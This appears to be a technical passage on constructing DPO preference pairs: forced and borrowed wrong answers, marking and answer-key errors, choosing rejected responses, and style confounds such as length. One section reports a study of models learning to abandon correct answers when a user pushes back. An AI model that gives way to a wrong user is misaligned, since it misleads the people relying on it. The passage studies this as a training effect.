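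The effect of a DPO pair depends on which response sounds more certain. If the rejected responses argue confidently for a forced answer and the chosen ones contain natural hesitation, the model may learn to hesitate more. If the chosen responses are polished rationales written from an answer key and the rejected ones are the model's own hesitant attempts, the model may learn to stop checking its work, which could be much more harmful.

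### Does it matter where the rejected response comes from?

No published experiment seems to compare borrowed arguments with natural errors while keeping everything else the same.

In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of forcing. They trained Qwen2-7B to judge which of two answers to a question was better and explain why. They sampled eight judgements per question and paired right ones with wrong ones. Because all eight sometimes favoured the same answer, they also told the model which answer was better, once truthfully and once falsely, and paired the two resulting judgements. They left these hints out of the training prompt.

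| Training data | Creative writing | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| Sampled pairs only | 61.3% | 77.4% | 68.2% |
| Sampled and hinted pairs | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |

The gains from adding hinted pairs were statistically significant for creative writing and maths but not for code. These gains show that forced reasoning can be useful in DPO, even though the model wrote it to support a given verdict. But hints also produced pairs for questions that would otherwise have had none, so part of the gain may come from covering more questions. The model also wrote both responses in each hinted pair with a hint, whereas a developer who borrows only the rejected argument pairs a hinted response with an unhinted one.

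Training improved the verdicts more than the reasoning behind them. GPT-4o rated the trained judge's reasons as increasingly correct but less consistent with its verdicts. In one case, the judge picked the right solution to a maths problem after describing the wrong one as accurate. Ye and colleagues suspect the inconsistency arose because the labels covered only the verdicts. The same could happen with borrowed reasoning, and it would go undetected if only the final letter were marked.

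*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that methods generally worked better if they sampled new responses during training or, like DPO, trained the model to make some responses less likely. New samples were especially useful when the best responses were ones the starting model rarely wrote. However, the study compared training methods, and both natural errors and borrowed arguments are normally generated before DPO begins. The results support using the model's current behaviour but don't show how much harm forcing an error does.

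In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the chosen and rejected responses separately. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general instructions, with responses that a reward model had sorted into five levels of quality. The table shows the length-adjusted win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of a comparison model.

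| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 80.4% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 80.8% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 80.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 79.0% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 79.3% |

Changing the quality of the rejected response moved the win rate by at most 2.9 points, while improving the chosen response from low to best raised it by 10.7. These results are about the quality of a response, not its origin, so they don't settle whether it matters if a wrong argument is forced or natural. Another experiment in the same study suggests that origin does matter. Making 10% of the data self-generated, with the quality of the chosen responses unchanged, raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger change than any from the quality of the rejected response. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 80.8% to 82.2%, which is within the range of chance by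 the earlier rule of thumb. Using 20% gave no further improvement.

Their theory also leaves room for origin to matter. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the model that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

When the chosen responses are always right, $\pi_w$ is zero for every wrong response. The formula then gives zero probability to any error that appears on the rejected side. For an error that appears on neither side, the ratio is 0/0, so the formula doesn't determine its probability. If the rejected side contains only borrowed arguments, the model's natural errors appear on neither side. Whether DPO reduces them depends on how well the network generalises from the borrowed arguments to the natural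 errors.

The safest policy is therefore to keep natural errors wherever sampling finds them and to borrow, if at all, only for the missing options.

### Making borrowed pairs more natural

One remedy is to build the chosen response the same way, by forcing the correct option in answer-first format and moving its argument in front of the answer. Both responses then state the conclusion early and sound like justifications, so these features largely cancel in the DPO gradient. Ye and colleagues' hinted pairs have the same symmetry. However, this makes the reasoning in the chosen response worse, and Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response matters most. Some developers also add a loss term that raises the probability of chosen responses, which here would directly teach the model to justify an answer before working it out.

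Another remedy is to have the model rewrite the borrowed argument in the target format, as step-by-step working that makes the same mistake and states the result only at the end. For the coat, this should produce something like the natural error in the earlier table. The model may correct the mistake as it rewrites, so the developer has to check the final option and the faulty step. Some of the original tone may also remain. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a model that saw one of its own confident responses wrote a slightly longer and less confident one, but the new response was still far from the model's normal style.

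A third option is to measure how natural the argument is. The developer calculates its average log-probability per token under the reference model and the reasoning-first prompt, then does the same for natural errors on similar questions. If the natural errors average −0.4 and 95% of them are above −0.7, a borrowed argument at −1.1 should be rewritten or dropped. The developer should sample the natural errors at a temperature of 1.0, because higher temperatures produce more unlikely tokens.

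Some gap in log-probability is unavoidable for a rare option. If the model reaches C in only 0.03% of its reasoning-first samples, a genuine argument for C will typically have a total log-probability about 8 lower than an ordinary response, or 0.2 per token over 40 tokens. The average per token can also hide an unnatural transition. If 39 tokens have a log-probability of −0.3 and the opening token has −9, the average is −0.52, which looks normal. The developer should therefore also check the least likely tokens, especially at the start and just before the final letter.

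Comparing the same tokens with and without the forced letter shows more precisely what forcing changed. In *Negative Self-Distillation*, Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) used this kind of comparison in a different training method. They had the model write a normal solution, then calculated each token's probability under the normal prompt and again with an added prompt that encouraged careless reasoning. Training penalised only the tokens that the careless prompt made more likely. This raised average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks by 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 points for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

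For a borrowed argument, the comparison would probably flag phrases such as "is correct because", which are common after a forced letter and rare at the start of free reasoning. It would also flag tokens that carry the mistake, such as the £80 in "a quarter of £80", so a developer can't simply delete every flagged token.

Pei and colleagues' method avoids the mismatch because it penalises tokens in solutions that the model wrote freely. But its gains may not depend on realistic mistakes. When they replaced the careless prompt with irrelevant Wikipedia articles, the 4-billion-parameter model improved by a similar amount.

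## Checking the pairs and choosing how plausible the errors should be

Sampling, branching and forcing all produce candidate responses. Before pairing them, the developer has to confirm that the rejected ones are wrong and the chosen ones are right. This usually leaves more wrong responses than the training needs, so the developer has to decide which to use.

### Right answers marked wrong

A marking script finds the final answer in a response and compares it with the answer key. Even on a simple question, it can pick out the wrong number. If a response to the coat question ends "so the coat now costs £75, which is £5 less than at the start", a script that takes the last number reads 5 and marks the correct response wrong.

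*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports how many correct answers three extraction rules counted in the same outputs. A strict rule that recognised only a marked final-answer line counted 1,159, and taking the last number counted 1,192. A looser set of patterns counted only 720, because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic. A developer using the loose patterns to build pairs would therefore have put at least 472 right answers on the rejected side.

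The comparison can also fail, for example when the response gives 0.5 and the key gives 1/2. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a test of four configurations of common maths checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the right answer but written differently. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) likewise found that popular rule-based checkers rejected some right answers.

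*TinyV* (2025) used language models to re-mark maths responses that a rule-based checker had rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected responses were correct. The most common causes of these mistaken rejections were differences in language, formatting and notation.

A checker doesn't have to be very bad to produce a figure like that. Suppose a model answers a share $a$ of questions correctly, and the marking wrongly fails a share $e$ of the right answers but never passes a wrong one. The share of "wrong" responses that are really right is then

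$$\frac{ae}{ae + (1-a)}$$

| Model's true accuracy | Marking fails 2% of right answers | Marking fails 10% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 9% |
| 80% | 7% | 29% |
| 95% | 28% | 66% |

The 10% column is realistic. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that marked 10.4% of right answers as wrong on a set of 500 maths problems. The same checker does more damage as the model improves, so a developer who trains in several rounds should recheck the labels each time.

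Sampling answers to an easy question until the script marks one wrong makes this worse. If the model is right 98% of the time and the script marks 10% of right answers wrong, the first answer it marks wrong will in fact be right 83% of the time.

### Wrong answer keys

The answer key can be wrong too. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a coding test, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of graded reasoning steps. To get answers that were certain to be wrong, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) re-verified a model's apparent mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of them were right.

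An error in the answer key does more harm than a failure to match a right answer to the key. If the script marks a right answer as wrong, the pair usually contains two right responses. Training on that pair teaches the model nothing about correctness, but still makes one of the right responses less likely. If the key itself is wrong, the pair is reversed, and DPO trains the model to prefer the wrong answer to the right one.

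The loss gives more weight to pairs with lower margins. If the model learns the correct pairs without fitting the reversed ones, the reversed pairs therefore also gain influence during training.

The most suspicious questions are those where nearly all the samples agree on an answer that doesn't match the key. Sometimes the model has a real misconception, and its answer makes an excellent rejected response, but sometimes the key is wrong. A person or a stronger model should check these questions before training.

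### Using a model as a second marker

A language model can recognise that "£75" and "seventy-five pounds" are the same answer. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgements of Qwen2.5-72B with those of human markers on 200 short factual answers. The model accepted none of the 80 wrong answers but rejected 16 of the 120 right ones, so 17% of the 96 answers it marked wrong were right. This judge would be safe for selecting chosen responses but not rejected ones.

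Other judges are too lenient. Gupta and Joshi cite one that passed 33.6% of wrong answers on the same 500 maths problems. A sensible precaution is to mark each response with both a script and a model, and keep it only if the two marks agree. This discards some good responses, but sampling usually provides plenty.

### Unfinished and garbled text

A response cut off at the length limit may contain no mistakes. Suppose the model writes "The price rises to £100. A quarter of £100 is £25" and then runs out of tokens. A script that takes the last number as the answer will extract 25 and mark the response wrong, although every word is correct. DPO would then make the correct working less likely.

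Gupta and Joshi note that in reinforcement learning, penalising truncated responses adds noise to the reward. Leaving them out helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long. There is little reason to keep them in preference pairs, because the developer wants examples of wrong reasoning and an unfinished response may not contain any. They are easy to remove, because the generation software normally records whether a response ended by itself or hit the limit.

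Garbled text is harder to catch, because it can happen to contain an option letter or a number. Reading a random sample of the rejected responses can reveal it. If a sample of 60 contains no gibberish, the true rate is probably below 5%, by the same reasoning as for a model that never errs in $n$ samples.

### Chosen solutions that are right by luck

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. For the coat question, it might write, "£80 looks too easy and £60 looks too low, so the answer is A." The script would accept this as a chosen response, and DPO would make that kind of guessing more likely.

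Lucky guesses make up a larger share of a model's right answers on hard questions. If a model finds the right option by sound reasoning in 80% of its attempts and guesses among three options in the rest, guesses make up 8% of its right answers. If sound reasoning succeeds in 50% of attempts, they make up 25%, and at 20% they make up 57%.

Models reach the right answer by luck less often when the answer is an open-ended number. The hand check for *Step-Controlled DPO* found 2 faulty steps among 369, which affected at most 2.3% of the solutions. But those problems came from school-level and competition sets, and a 7-billion-parameter model could already find the answers.

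The rate is far higher on harder problems. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collected solutions to 146 competition problems from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The models gave the right final answer to 117 of them, but mathematics graduate students judged the reasoning sound in only 58 of those 117, or 49.6%.

| Source of the problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
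|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 52 | 53.8% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 13 | 0% |
| OpenMathReasoning | 52 | 57.7% |

These figures reflect a stricter standard as well as harder problems. The students counted a solution as flawed if it relied on a pattern from a few cases without proving that it always held. Such a solution may contain no false statement, and a looser check might have passed it.

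In *Hard2Verify* (2025), human graders marked 780 of 1,860 steps (42%) wrong in solutions to even harder problems, which were open-ended and at the limit of what models could do in 2025. This rate isn't directly comparable with 2 in 369, because not all of these solutions had right answers.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) includes a prompt for finding lucky solutions. The judge is told to look for the earliest flawed step even if the final answer is right, and the listed flaws include random guessing, skipped steps and arithmetic errors. Judges miss some of these flaws. Guo and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well Gemini 2.0 Flash identified flawed solutions. F1 combines the share of flawed solutions that the judge flagged with the share of flagged solutions that were actually flawed. The model scored 75.9% when it judged whole solutions and 83.4% with a method that checked each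 step separately.

For multiple-choice questions, the developer can also remove the options and ask again. A model that can work out the price of the coat will still reach £75, while one that was choosing between £60, £75 and £80 probably won't. This doesn't work for questions such as "Which of these is the best measure?", whose options are part of the question. For those questions, a written rationale from the answer key may work better as the chosen response.

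### Why the worst response is a poor choice

Once the labels are reliable, the developer could use the worst wrong response as the rejected one in each pair, since it gives the clearest contrast. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this strategy in *Finding the Sweet Spot* on general instructions, where there is no answer key and a reward model scores each response. They sampled between 5 and 400 responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then paired the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored one.

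The table shows the length-adjusted win rate of the trained model. The middle column gives the average position of the lowest score, assuming the scores are normally distributed.

| Samples per prompt | Lowest score, in standard deviations below the mean | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 2.3 | 43.0% |
| 400 | 3.0 | 42.0% |

The win rate fell with more samples, even though the best of 400 responses is better than the best of five. The lowest-scored response also became more extreme. Xiao and colleagues then kept the highest-scored of the 400 as the chosen response and varied the rejected one.

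| Score of the rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| One standard deviation below | 48.3% |
| At the mean | 48.2% |
| One standard deviation above | 42.3% |
| Two standard deviations above | 28.4% |

They recommend a rejected response that scores about two standard deviations below the mean. Using it instead of the lowest-scoring response gains 7.1 points, and by the earlier rule of thumb a gap of 3.5 points would be significant on this 805-question benchmark. Differences among choices from the mean to two standard deviations below it are much too small to matter. The results therefore support a broad range of acceptable rejected responses, with clear losses at both ends.

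Xiao and colleagues attribute the worse results at the bottom end to a very large reward gap saturating the DPO loss. But their calculation puts the reward model's scores into the loss, while the actual loss contains only log-probabilities, and every pair starts with a margin of 0 however far apart its scores are. In their training curves, pairs of the highest and lowest responses reached the lowest training loss, so they were easy to separate, but they didn't produce the best model. The lowest of 400 responses is probably unusual, and a model can learn to avoid unusual responses without improving its normal answers.

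For developers who can't generate hundreds of samples, they suggest rejecting the lowest-scored of five random responses and choosing the highest-scored of all the samples. They treat the lowest of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five would average only 1.2 standard deviations below, and reaching 2 would take about 27 samples. The shortcut is still reasonable because rejected responses in that range worked about equally well.

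This experiment was about the quality of chat responses, and the same pattern did not appear in GSM8K accuracy. Models trained with the shortcut scored between 75.2% and 77.3%, compared with 75.1% before training, with no trend as the number of samples grew. For questions with an answer key, the finding suggests discarding the worst-looking wrong responses, but it doesn't show that this improves accuracy.

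### The most frequent wrong answer

The developer can also avoid oddities by counting wrong answers. They draw, say, 16 responses, group the wrong ones by final answer and use one from the largest group as the rejected response. In the coat example this would usually be B. The method needs no reward model and targets the model's most common mistake. However, it is unusually vulnerable to errors in the answer key, because when the key is wrong, the right answer will often be the most frequent "error".

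Yang and colleagues used this method in *Beyond Reasoning* to train three models to recall facts without reasoning. The chosen response was the reference answer, and the rejected one was the most frequent wrong answer among 16 samples. Across four question sets, DPO raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 points. Reinforcement learning, which kept sampling new answers as the model changed, raised it by 7.5 points.

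They tested only one way of picking the rejected answer, so the weak result may have little to do with the choice of error. The pairs stayed fixed throughout training, and the chosen answers did not come from the model. The responses were also very short, so it is unclear how well the method works when the rejected response includes a chain of reasoning.

### Corrupted digits and weaker models

A developer can also produce wrong responses without sampling the model at all. Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, took the written solutions to GSM8K problems and replaced every digit in a step with a random one. A step from the coat question might change like this:

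| Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|
| A quarter of £100 is £25, which leaves £75. | A quarter of £739 is £08, which leaves £41. |

The prompt contained the question and the correct steps so far, and each pair consisted of two versions of the next step. For comparison, weaker models also wrote rejected steps. Falcon2-11B was trained with SFT and then DPO.

| Source of the rejected steps | GSM8K, one per chosen step | GSM8K, three per chosen step |
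|---|---|---|
| Corrupted digits | 58.9% | 59.3% |
| Llama-7B | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 53.7% | 51.4% |

The original model scored 54.7%, and SFT alone raised that to 55.4%. Corrupted digits therefore added 3.5 points over SFT alone, which is significant by the rule of thumb. Their 2.8-point lead over Llama-7B is only just significant. Training on Gemma's steps left the model slightly worse than SFT alone.

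All the rejected steps in the table have random numbers. The weaker models sometimes wrote valid steps, so Lahlou and colleagues corrupted the digits in those models' steps too. The rows differ in wording, which matches the chosen step exactly in the first row and comes from another model in the other two. The first row's better result is therefore stronger evidence for keeping the wording the same than for preferring artificial errors to natural ones.

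Corrupting digits can't produce the mistake of thinking that a 25% rise and a 25% fall cancel out, and it doesn't help with questions about which measure of return to use. It also doesn't target the model's own errors, since few models would write that a quarter of £739 is £08.

Random errors also did surprisingly well on visual puzzles. *DIARC* (Yang, Li and Wang, 2026) used puzzles in which a model has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The rejected grids were damaged copies of the correct one. Some of the damage was structured, such as thickening or hollowing out the shapes, while the rest scattered noise or swapped cells at random.

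Across three models and five benchmarks, the best structured method raised accuracy by an average of 2.04 points, and random damage raised it by 1.66. One benchmark, on which four puzzles are worth 8.7 points, accounts for much of both average gains. On another, three of the four methods lowered one model's score. The near-misses may have been slightly better than random damage, but a 0.38-point difference is poor evidence for that.

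### Training a model to be convincingly wrong

In February 2026, a group of researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate model, the generator, to write solutions that look right but end in the wrong answer. The generator wrote eight solutions to each problem at a temperature of 1.0, and training favoured those that scored highest on a four-part reward.

- Format: a response with no properly marked answer, or no real step-by-step working, received −1 whatever its other merits.
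- Wrongness: the final answer had to be incorrect.
- Apparent quality: a reward model with 4 billion parameters scored how good the solution looked. The researchers sorted its scores into broad bands, so that the generator couldn't gain by exploiting tiny differences.
- Reasoning: a language model graded the solution from 0 to 3 on whether the steps were relevant, whether they supported the conclusion, whether the response followed instructions, and whether it avoided repetition.

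The last two parts had equal weights. The researchers then applied DPO to three models already trained with reinforcement learning. The chosen responses were the model's own correct solutions, and the rejected responses came from one of three sources. The table gives the published averages over seven benchmarks, five of them in maths.

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary sampled errors | Errors obtained with a model judge | Generator's errors |
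|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.43 | 38.86 | 38.69 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.14 | 28.28 | 31.98 | 32.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.53 | 24.01 | 22.46 | 24.77 |

Ordinary sampled errors lowered every model's average score, while the generator's errors raised it by 0.24 to 0.55 points. The published averages are too low because each is the sum of seven scores divided by eight. Dividing by seven gives gains of 0.28 to 0.63 points and doesn't change the ranking.

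The abstract gives an average improvement of 2.03% over the RL-trained models, which matches neither version of the averages. As percentages of the earlier scores, the gains are 1.2%, 1.7% and 1.0%.

They also checked whether the generator's solutions were plausible. The distance between their reward model's score distributions for these solutions and for correct ones was 1.12, compared with 3.70 for ordinary errors. But they had trained the generator to score well on that same reward model, so this mainly confirms that the training worked. A separate model provided better evidence of a real difference. It found mostly false facts and misused theorems in the generator's solutions, and mostly faulty logic in the ordinary errors.

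### What happens without the wrongness requirement

The researchers also removed parts of the reward one at a time. Each time, they trained a new generator and used its output for DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not received the additional reinforcement learning.

| Reward used for the generator | Five maths benchmarks | Two other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO (starting point) | 33.28 | 57.93 |
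| All parts | 34.53 | 61.83 |
| Without wrongness | 26.99 | 49.76 |
| Without format | 31.54 | 55.65 |
| Without the quality score | 32.32 | 59.42 |
| With the quality score not sorted into bands | 32.34 | 59.44 |

When the reward no longer required solutions to be wrong, the model scored 6.3 points below its starting point in maths and 8.2 points below it on the other tests. Both falls are much larger than chance would explain. The rest of the reward still favoured well-presented, convincing solutions, many of which could now be correct, so DPO made good solutions less likely. This is an extreme case of labelling error, and the maths loss is about five times the maths gain from the full method.

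Without the format requirement, the generator could produce a "wrong" response just by leaving out the answer or breaking the layout. The maths score fell 1.7 points from the starting point. That drop could be chance, but a developer would still have good reason to remove such responses.

### Whether the gains settle the matter

The gains from plausible errors are too small to show that plausibility helps. For Qwen2.5-7B, the seven-benchmark average rose by 0.5 points, but its standard error is up to about 1.5 points, so a gain would have to approach 3 points to be significant. AIME 2024 accounts for the whole gain: the changes on the seven benchmarks add up to 3.66 points, and AIME 2024 alone rose by 3.67, which is about one more problem out of 30.

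All three models improved with the generator's errors, but if the errors had no effect, all three would still improve by chance one time in eight.

Ordinary errors clearly harmed only one model, Qwen2.5-3B, which lost 4.4 points on the recalculated average and fell from 69.2% to 63.4% on 500 maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B's average fell only because of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options, where its score dropped to 21.2%, no better than guessing. On the other six benchmarks, ordinary errors raised Llama's average by 0.9 points, compared with 0.2 for the generator's errors.

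The training settings may have made ordinary errors look worse than they are. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 0.00001, about 33 times the 0.0000003 that Xiao and colleagues used for a model of similar size. Large updates could do more damage when the rejected responses are easy to tell apart from the chosen ones. Pang and colleagues and Tu and colleagues obtained substantial gains from ordinary sampled errors, using models that had not had this kind of reinforcement learning first.

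A better experiment would take errors the model made itself, confirm that they are wrong, and sort them into bands of plausibility. It would train on each band with the same chosen responses, the same number of pairs and several random seeds. Detecting a true difference of half a point would take about 38,000 test questions, but 2,400 would be enough for a difference of 2 points. Until someone runs this experiment, the extra reward model and generator are hard to justify. A developer can get most of the likely benefit by checking the labels, discarding the least plausible errors and keeping the wording of the two responses in each pair as similar as possible.

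## What the model can learn instead of correctness

Even if a developer checks every label, a model trained with DPO can learn to distinguish chosen from rejected responses without learning which answers are right. The multiple-choice data that Yamamoto and Kawahara built for *Style-Debiased DPO* is an extreme case. Each of its 26,291 pairs contains a reference answer, which is chosen, and the model's own answer to the same question, which is rejected. Only about a third of the rejected responses are factually wrong, but 98% are longer than the chosen ones, so always picking the shorter response would get nearly every label right.

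The model can lower its loss on these pairs just by writing shorter answers. Each method of producing rejected responses tends to make them differ from the chosen ones in something besides correctness, such as length, and a developer can check for most of these differences before training.

### What each method leaves behind

| Source of the difference | What may mark the rejected response | Check before training |
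|---|---|---|
| High sampling temperature | Stray words | Compare the average and lowest token probabilities on the two sides |
| Forcing a wrong answer | Phrases that justify, such as "is correct because" | Count these phrases on each side |
| Borrowing an answer-first argument | The answer comes before the working | Measure how far into the response the final answer first appears |
| A person or stronger model wrote the chosen response | The model's own wording and layout | Train a classifier on common words and punctuation |
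| Length | More or fewer words | Count how often the rejected response is longer |
| Option letters | One letter turns up too often | Count each letter on each side |

To compare these marks, the developer can turn each one into a guessing rule and measure how many pairs it labels correctly. Random guessing would get 50% right. In the earlier example of stray tokens, the chosen responses were sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and the rejected ones at 1.2. The rule rejects the response that contains a stray token and guesses at random if both or neither do. It labels 73% of the pairs correctly when responses are 300 tokens long, but only 54% when they are 30 tokens long.

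Option letters usually reveal less about which response is correct. In the earlier example of a model that favours B, a rule that rejects the response with answer B, and guesses at random when neither has it, gets 57% of the pairs right.

A simple classifier such as logistic regression can combine these clues. It needs only the differences between the two responses in word count, punctuation, common function words and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is per token. The developer should calculate perplexity without the question in the prompt, since otherwise a wrong answer would look improbable partly because it is wrong. All pairs from one question have to go into the same set, training or test, because recipes like the finance one reuse a chosen response in several pairs. With 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy above about 53% is unlikely to be luck.

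A score above chance doesn't prove that the pairs are faulty, because natural mistakes have a style too. A model may write less, or less fluently, when it makes a mistake. The developer can measure this by running the same classifier on right and wrong answers that the model wrote at one temperature under one prompt. If it scores 60% there and 85% on the training pairs, most of the difference comes from how the developer made the pairs. The developer can test forced or borrowed arguments more precisely by comparing them with natural errors. Both sets are wrong, so any difference between them comes mostly from the method.

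The evidence supports only part of the argument about high-temperature text. La Rosa measured how often high-temperature sampling ruins a response, and Wu and colleagues measured how it makes a model less certain of the next token. Other experiments show that DPO can learn differences unrelated to correctness. Together, these results suggest that DPO would learn to avoid stray tokens if the rejected responses were full of them, but they don't test this directly. The effect may also be small in practice, since accuracy still rose when Lu and colleagues sampled rejected endings at temperatures up to 1.4 and chosen ones at 1. The warnings about justifying phrases, misplaced answers and option letters are also inferences, drawn from the loss.

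A direct test would train two models with the same chosen responses, one with errors sampled at temperature 1.0 and the other with errors sampled at 1.2. It would then measure each model's accuracy with ordinary sampling and with the model always choosing its most likely token. If the errors sampled at 1.2 had only made the model more confident, they would improve accuracy under ordinary sampling and leave it unchanged when the model always chooses its most likely token.

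### When someone else wrote the chosen response

*More is Less* (2025) compares two ways of building pairs for safety training. One pairs GPT-4o's responses with the model's own, and the other uses only the model's own responses, ranked by a reward model. A linear classifier separated chosen from rejected responses by a wide margin in the GPT-4o data. Models trained on pairs this easy to separate seemed to learn surface patterns instead of anything about safety. The relationship between separability and safety was not linear, and pairs that are almost impossible to separate may not teach a model much either.

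A classifier can also miss the data responsible for a behaviour. Blank and colleagues searched the preference data that had made their model more likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure. Only 4% of the examples had several turns. The user corrected a fact in 11 examples, and the model did not wrongly give way in any of them. Removing up to 60,000 of the examples that an attribution method linked to the behaviour had little effect.

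The behaviour of the two models that wrote the responses was a much better guide. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on data from different pairs of writers. They measured how often the writer of the chosen responses gave way to a user who was wrong ($s_C$), and how often the writer of the rejected responses did ($s_R$). The log ratio $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ explained 76% of the variation among the trained models. In the original data, $s_C$ was 22.5 times $s_R$, which gives a log ratio of 3.1. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels gives −3.1.

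SFT on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of the increase, so most of it came from the contrast between the writers. Six other losses that contrast good and bad responses had an effect at least as strong as DPO's. Larger models tended to give way more often, so the result could partly reflect other differences between large and small models. Even so, a developer who takes chosen responses from a stronger model should first test that model for habits the trained model should not learn. If one model writes both responses under the same conditions, $s_C$ and $s_R$ are equal and the logarithm is zero.

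### Style-Debiased DPO

Sometimes the model never answers a question correctly, so the chosen response has to come from elsewhere. Yamamoto and Kawahara faced a similar problem with models they had trained on synthetic texts about a set of stories or facts. They wanted to use DPO to help the models recall the content of those texts. For the stories, they sampled the rejected responses at a temperature of 0.7.

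Many of the rejected responses differed from the reference answers only in style. One question asks how Charlie, the last man alive, feels about the Chrysler Building in a ruined city. The chosen and rejected responses both pick option C, that its grandeur is hollow without people. The chosen response is 76 words long and the rejected one is 116.

To find such pairs, Yamamoto and Kawahara had GPT-5 mini score each rejected response for factual agreement, from 0 to 1, and counted those below 0.5 as wrong. One of their two benchmarks, QuALITY, has multiple-choice questions about long stories, which the model had to answer from memory. The other, AToKE, has questions about facts that change, such as which football team a player belonged to in a given year. Only about 33% of the rejected responses were wrong on QuALITY and 15% on AToKE.

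Their method reverses the labels of the pairs that differ only in style, and gives the reversed pairs a weight $w$. Suppose every pair has the same style difference, and a share $p$ of the $N$ pairs also has a factual difference. At the start of training, the style differences cancel if

$$Np - wN(1-p) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If two of five pairs have a factual difference and the other three differ only in style, then $p$ is 2/5 and $w$ is (2/5)/(3/5), or 2/3. If each difference counts as one unit, the total pushes are as follows.

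| | Push towards correct facts | Push towards the chosen style |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO on all five pairs | 2 | 5 |
| Dropping the three style-only pairs | 2 | 2 |
| Reversing them with a weight of 2/3 | 2 | 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0 |

The middle row matters to anyone who filters rejected responses with an answer key. Filtering removes the harm to correct answers, but the model still learns style from the remaining pairs. On the two real datasets, the weights are about 0.5 and 0.17.

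Training on reversed pairs lowers the probability of the reference answers, including the token that ends them, and in early runs the models repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. In the working version, Yamamoto and Kawahara therefore left that token out of the loss. They also added a penalty whenever the probability of a correct rejected response fell below its starting value.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 56.2% on QuALITY before DPO. The filtered run kept only pairs whose rejected response was factually wrong. SamPO is a version of DPO that compares equal numbers of tokens from the two responses to remove the effect of length.

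| Method | Learning rate | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.000001 | 52.8% | 47.0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.0000005 | 56.0% | 54.6% |
| Ordinary DPO, filtered | 0.0000005 | 56.1% | 55.6% |
| SamPO | 0.0000005 | 57.3% | 57.3% |
| Style-Debiased DPO | 0.0000005 | 59.2% | 58.0% |

The effects were much larger on AToKE. The table gives overall accuracy from 0 to 1 for three base models.

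| Model | Rejected responses that were wrong | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Style-Debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 0.885 | 0.738 | 0.982 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13% | 0.844 | 0.485 | 0.890 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 73% | 0.684 | 0.673 | 0.916 |

Ordinary DPO did little damage to Gemma, whose rejected responses were mostly wrong, and a great deal to the two models whose rejected responses were mostly right. This is good evidence that lowering the probability of correct answers caused the damage. The size of the damage is less certain, because the AToKE runs used the higher of two learning rates, and on QuALITY, halving that rate removed almost all of ordinary DPO's loss in accuracy at the best checkpoint.

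The gain on QuALITY is also less certain than it appears from the 59.2% score. Three runs with different random seeds had best scores of 59.2%, 59.9% and 56.6%. At the end of training they scored 58.0%, 55.8% and 56.7%, an average of 56.8%, only 0.6 points above the starting model. Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score inflates the results of every method in the table.

Yamamoto and Kawahara report that accuracy falls from 59.2% to 55.8% without the reversal. But the run without it used the higher learning rate, at which the full method reached only 56.6%. The filtered run in the table is a fairer comparison because it used the lower rate, and the benefit measured against it is about 3 points.

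The method also depends on the judge, and no person checked its scores. Two scoring procedures, one of which showed the judge the original story, gave 33% and 11% as the share of wrong responses in the same multiple-choice pairs. If all pairs share one style difference, it cancels however the judge divides them, because the weight adjusts. The judge's factual mistakes do not cancel, because if it passes a wrong response as correct, the reversed pair trains the model to prefer the wrong answer.

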